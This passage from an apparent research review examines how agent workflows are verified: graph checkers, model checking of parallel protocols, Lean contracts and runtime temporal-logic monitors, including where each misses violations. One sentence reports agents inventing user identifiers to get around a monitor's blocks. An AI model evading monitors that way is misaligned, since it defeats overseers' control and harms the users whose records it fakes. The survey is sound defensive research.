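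If a developer modelled the greeting agent as a box whose only exit leads back to the weather agent, the machine would lack the transition that caused the failure. An accurate machine has an edge from each agent to every destination that the transfer tool accepts. Searching that machine finds the failing run without calling a language model. The machine also stays small, because only one agent has control at a time and the scaffold doesn't store who called whom, so the total number of states is the sum of the agents' states.

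Alternatively, the developer could let the weather agent call the greeting agent as a tool. The scaffold itself then returns control to the weather agent, so a box models the call accurately.

### Searching an extracted graph

Xavier and colleagues' checker, Agentproof, converts each workflow into a single flat graph. Every node has one of eight types, including tool, model call, router, human and subgraph. The checker then runs six structural checks:

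- Every exit is reachable from the entry.
- Every reachable node can still reach an exit.
- Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge out of a router is conditional.
- The graph contains a human step, if the developer requires one.
- Every tool node lists its tools.

A stricter version of the human check deletes all human nodes and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. In the running example, it would reject the original TOOL STEP, where an edge leads straight from *choose* to *write*, and accept the repaired one. However, one approval anywhere earlier on the path is enough to pass, so the check would accept a workflow that has an approval step at the start, then reads a web page, and then writes.

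For rules about order, developers can use seven forms:

- An event never occurs.
- One event follows another before the first recurs.
- One event follows another within k steps.
- Several events follow in sequence.
- A condition holds until an event occurs.
- Two rules both hold.
- At least one of two rules holds.

The checker compiles each rule into a finite automaton and then runs the ordinary product search for flat machines.

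None of the seven forms directly expresses the approval rule, which forbids a write between a read and the next approval. The search could use the three-state monitor for that rule, so the limitation is only in the rule language.

The forms can also be weaker than they look. Xavier and colleagues' example policy "deploy approval" requires an approval to follow each deployment, but the automaton they define reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before the approval. A workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval would pass.

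The test set consisted of 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, such as a drafted email that no edge connects to the sending step, and ten had no human step. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows and deliberately included typical mistakes, so the results show what the checker can detect but not how common the defects are.

The ten missing human steps are also not all clear violations. Xavier and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 for this check, with one false positive, and exclude debatable cases from the calculation. These figures imply that three of the ten are clear violations and six are debatable.

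The largest product searched had only 24 pairs, from a 12-node graph and a two-state automaton. Xavier and colleagues generated random graphs to test larger inputs. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a graph with 5,000 nodes and 10,713 edges.

Searching the graph can find faults that running the workflow misses. Xavier and colleagues also generated ten random runs of each workflow and tested them against the same rules. In one workflow, the graph search found a path with no review after an email draft, and none of the ten runs had taken that path.

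### Parallel branches in a flat graph

The extractor flattens an ADK tree by turning a sequential agent into a chain of edges, a loop agent into a chain with an edge back to the start, and a parallel agent into several edges that fan out from one node. The chain and the loop keep the original behaviour, but the fan-out loses part of it.

Xavier and colleagues define an execution trace as a single path through the graph. At a fan-out, a path follows only one branch, but in a real run all the branches execute and their events interleave. As a result, no path contains a violation that requires events from two branches.

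In the parallel version of the running example, two tasks can together break the approval rule even with the repaired TOOL STEP. But every path in the fan-out graph passes through only one task, and no single task can break the rule. The search would therefore report that the workflow is safe, even with the right monitor.

Xavier and colleagues prove that if their search finds no violation, no trace breaks the rule, and they describe the analysis as free of false negatives. That claim is correct for traces as they define them, but it does not extend to rules that combine events from parallel branches. This affects one of their case studies, an ADK pipeline for compliance review in which 3 of the 16 edges are parallel.

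The fan-out is also why flattening a parallel agent produces such a small graph here. The graph for the four parallel tasks has fewer than 100 nodes because the checker leaves out the tasks' 194,481 combinations of states.

### Exploring every order of parallel steps

TraceFix, a system by Xia and colleagues in which a language model designs a coordination protocol, does explore these combinations. It represents each agent as a separate process in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent algorithms. Each process is a sequence of steps that send or receive a message, or acquire or release a lock. Where a language model will make a decision at run time, the process contains a free choice between branches. The TLC model checker then visits every reachable combination of the agents' positions, the messages in transit and the owner of each lock.

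TLC checks four safety properties:

- The agents never reach a deadlock.
- Two agents never hold the same lock.
- No lock is still held at the end.
- No message is left unread at the end.

Each message channel can hold up to three messages by default. If a run would exceed this limit, the checker reports a violation instead of ignoring the run.

The errors the checker finds are hard to spot by hand. Xia and colleagues describe a reviewer agent that stops after three approvals. This works unless an automated test fails after a review. A developer agent then requests another review, which no agent will answer. The repaired reviewer waits until every developer has signalled that it is finished.

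The benchmark has 48 tasks, most with three to seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt for 30 of them, and the other 18 needed between one and four repairs. The smallest final protocol had 30 distinct states and the largest had 7.7 million. TLC checked each one in under a minute, and half in under a second.

Concurrency multiplies the number of states. In a version of the dining philosophers problem, where neighbouring agents share locks, the count rises from 336 states with three agents to 867,000 with seven, or about sevenfold for each additional agent and its lock. The total also depends on how often agents have to wait for one another. A software project with seven agents and 20 message channels has only about 12,000 states, presumably because agents can't act while waiting for a message, which leaves fewer possible orders of steps.

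Xia and colleagues conclude that checking time does not track the number of states. This conclusion seems too strong, because the three checks that took longer than 30 seconds all involved more than two million states.

TraceFix has no nesting. An agent's process contains only coordination steps, and the model omits what the agent does with its other tools between them. This keeps each process small. It also resembles the restriction that parallel components never synchronize inside their nested machines, under which hierarchy makes concurrent systems only slightly harder to check. Because the model omits those actions, TraceFix cannot check the approval rule unless the developer turns reads, writes and approvals into coordination steps.

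How much ordinary frameworks need this kind of check depends on the construct. Xia and colleagues write in an online summary that LangGraph and ADK avoid coordination hazards by construction, but in the paper they say that ADK's concurrent execution with shared state creates them. Both statements can be true of different constructs, since sequential and loop agents run one at a time and parallel agents run concurrently.

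### Contracts for sub-workflows

*Lean4Agent* comes closest to preserving the hierarchy. It describes workflows in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each step has a contract with preconditions that must hold before the step and postconditions that should hold after it. For each step, the checker tests whether earlier steps establish its preconditions.

In one example, a step that writes an answer needs a list of passages and a summary, but the step before it produces only a list of snippets. The check fails and reports the missing fields. In another, a workflow runs four parallel branches but has no step to gather their results, so the next step cannot read the variables it needs, which exist only inside the branches. The checks on parallel steps cover which data is available, not the order in which the branches run.

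A sub-workflow also has a contract covering its inputs and outputs. A checker can verify the sub-workflow against this contract once and then rely on the contract wherever another workflow calls the sub-workflow. Summaries work in much the same way, but a model checker computes a summary by searching the machine, whereas a contract has to be written. In *Lean4Agent*, a language model writes the contracts from the instructions for each step.

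Contracts could express part of the approval rule. The developer could make *approved* a precondition of *write*, and the check would reject an edge directly from *choose* to *write*. But the rule also requires a later *read* to cancel an earlier approval, and in the published examples steps only add facts.

A more basic difference is that *Lean4Agent* assumes only that the language model can meet each step's postconditions, whereas a safety property has to hold for every output the scaffold accepts. The proof therefore shows that the workflow's steps fit together, which helps find design errors, but it does not rule out a harmful run.

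The experiments test whether workflows that pass the check perform better. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 40 workflows, and the researchers picked three that passed and three that failed for each of two benchmarks. They ran these with five language models. On 50 hard software engineering problems, the workflows that passed solved 58.3% on average, and those that failed solved 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

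Each group had only three workflows, so some of the difference may come from the particular workflows chosen. In a more direct follow-up test, the researchers changed one failing workflow so that its steps shared the earlier conversation, which they previously couldn't access. The workflow then passed the check, and GPT-5.2's success rate with it rose from 52% to 62%.

### Monitors that see one run at a time

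Some tools monitor an actual run by checking its events against temporal rules, so they need no model of the workflow. Nesting causes them no difficulty because a run is a sequence of events however deeply its steps are nested. The handoff experiment with the weather agent used such a monitor. It detected the three failures because they occurred in those runs, but the ten successful runs with the stronger model did not rule the failure out.

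*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses rules that can refer to data as well as order, such as "every file the agent opens must eventually be closed". Its checker can score a finished run or check each tool call before the call takes effect. In the second mode, it can stop a violation of a safety property, but it has to wait until the run ends to judge "eventually" rules, because the required event might still occur.

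The tool records each call's name, arguments, result and position in the run, but not the chain of sub-workflows that led to the call. To enforce a rule such as "no write in the fourth task", the developer would have to add that information to the events.

Whether such a monitor guarantees anything depends on how it responds to a violation. In one setting Elkoussy and Perez tested, the monitor blocks a forbidden call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. This improved compliance for five of seven language models. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and for four of the seven models it gave the worst results of the three settings tested.

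Blocking also does not ensure that the agent completes its task. In a study of customer service agents discussed by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. This was partly because they invented user identifiers to get around the blocks. The study used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

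Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and score a finished run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. A run that scores 0.95 may therefore still have broken a critical rule.

The same caution applies to accuracy scores for checkers. Dantas and colleagues used a language model to translate written plans into state machines, which they then ran through a model checker. With GPT-5, the method reached an F1 score of 96.3% at classifying whether plans conformed to their specifications. F1 combines precision and recall, so the score measures how well the verdicts matched the labels on one benchmark. Each verdict is a proof about the translated state machine, and nobody verified that the translations preserved the plans' meaning.

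### Flattening at the sizes reported so far

When checking a temporal rule, none of these checkers searches a shared sub-workflow once and reuses the summary for every caller. Dantas and colleagues' review of verification methods for agents does not mention a checker that does this. The review describes some checkers as compositional because the developer can divide the rules by subject, such as tool calls and human approval, but these checkers do not divide the workflow itself.

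A checker for sequential workflows has little need for summaries at the reported sizes. Xavier and colleagues report workflows with at most 13 nodes after flattening, and they write that 5,000 nodes is far more than any production workflow they have encountered. The running example grows by a factor of about five with each level of shared calls, so it would pass 5,000 flat states only at the sixth level. At ten levels it would have about 6.9 million states, fewer than TLC explored in 45 seconds for the largest protocol in the TraceFix benchmark. This comparison is rough because a monitor adds states and the time per state varies between models.

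The state space reaches the same size much sooner when tasks run in parallel. Five copies of TASK running at once have about 4 million combinations of states, and six have about 86 million. Concurrency is therefore a more pressing obstacle than flattening for current agent workflows, and summaries alone do not remove it.

Dantas and colleagues write that existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions and that exhaustive model checking still cannot handle tasks with hundreds of actions. This seriously limits methods that check each plan as the language model writes it. A workflow with a loop, however, needs no additional states for a longer run unless the scaffold stores data from earlier rounds and later transitions depend on it.

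There is little evidence about how large agent workflows typically are. Xavier and colleagues wrote their own workflows, and the TraceFix tasks come from a benchmark designed to make coordination difficult. Neither study measured how many levels deep developers reuse sub-workflows in deployed agents, and that depth determines how much flattening multiplies the states. Xavier and colleagues expect graphs to grow as developers combine more agents and nest more workflows, and they plan to collect workflows from public code repositories.
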